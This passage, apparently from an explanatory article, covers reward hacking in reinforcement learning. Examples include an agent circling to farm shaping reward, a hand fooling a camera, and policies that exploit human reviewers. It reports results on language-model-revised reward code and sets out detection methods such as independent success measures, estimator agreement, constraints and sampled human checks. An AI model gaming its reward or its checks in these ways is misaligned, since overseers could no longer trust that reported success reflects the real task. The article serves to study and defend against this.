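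In one case, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. The hovering condition explains this behavior, because at the study's discount factor of 0.99, an endless 0.02 per step adds up to 2. Even if a quarter of the agent's actions are turns, which earn nothing, circling yields about 1.5, more than a success bonus of 1.

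The researchers tried to repair the generated rewards instead of requiring the potential-based form. After a short training run, a program gave the language model the success rate, the average reward, and warnings about likely faults. The language model could then revise its code up to three times.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
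| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava wall | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Revision helped most on tasks with clear stages, such as finding a key. The gains on the two simulated arms were much smaller, and in the lava task the generated rewards did worse than no shaping.

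Part of the improvement came from better instructions. Only the revision prompt listed common faults. When Wang and colleagues gave both prompts the same guidance and repeated two tasks with three language models, none of the six differences between first attempts and revisions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A complete description of the simulator also removed detectable misuse of its interface.

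### Finding and limiting the damage

The most direct protection is a success measure that does not share the training reward's errors. If the gripper's reward comes from a camera, this could be a contact switch on the target. If the switch becomes part of the reward, the arm can learn to exploit the switch's faults too, so the designer needs some measure that training never uses. In the microwave experiment, only the simulator's success test showed that the high-scoring policies did not close the door.

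An independent measure also makes early stopping possible. In the search example, the best point to stop is after about 30 candidates, but the score keeps rising beyond it. Real tests can reveal the drop in performance, but distinguishing the 94% success rate at 30 candidates from the 90% at 100 takes roughly 370 test attempts of each policy. Stopping early cannot help when optimizing the proxy makes real performance worse from the start, as it did for the cleaning robot.

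#### Agreement between estimators

Comparing estimates that fail in different ways can reveal an error. *Robo-Dopamine* optionally compares two of its three progress estimates, one relative to the start of the task and the other relative to the goal. These tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones. The method divides their difference by their average to get a discrepancy Δ, then multiplies the update to the progress estimate by exp(−αΔ²), where the designer chooses α.

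With α = 1, estimates of 0.75 and 0.85 give a weight of 0.98, so the update is almost unchanged. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 give a weight of 0.24. The check cannot catch an error that both estimates share. Because both come from the same network and images, a hand that hides the object could make them equally wrong. Errors from a second camera or a different kind of sensor would be more independent.

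An automatic warning can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged a reward as suspicious when its average was high but the success rate was below 20%. In the corridor task, removing this warning raised the average success rate from 71% to 100%, although each figure came from only three runs. Even a good shaping reward can have a high average before the agent has learned to finish the task, so the warning may have led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

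#### Constraints

Dharna and colleagues distinguish between flaws in the reward and gaps in the environment's rules. Designers usually rewrite a flawed reward, while a gap in the rules calls for fixing a bug or adding a constraint. For example, a designer could keep the gripper out of the space between the camera and the target.

Constraints can give stronger guarantees than penalties. Osei notes that in the cleaning task, if the program stopped the robot from covering or abandoning more than K pieces, the number of deliveries could never fall more than K below the sensor gain. Osei did not test this version. The guarantee also depends on the list of forbidden behaviours being complete, which is realistic on a 25-cell grid but much harder on a real workbench.

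#### Human checks

People can recognise faults that nobody thought to forbid. Anyone watching the Lego arm flip its brick would have known that it was not a grasp. But the camera-fooling hand shows that people can misjudge a robot when their view is poor, and that a policy trained on human judgements can exploit their weaknesses too.

A person therefore does best to check information the reward does not use, such as a view of the scene from another side, and to concentrate on attempts that earned the success reward. Reviewing every attempt takes a lot of work, but a sample can be enough to expose a common fault. If 10% of the rewarded attempts are fake, a person who reviews 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one fake.
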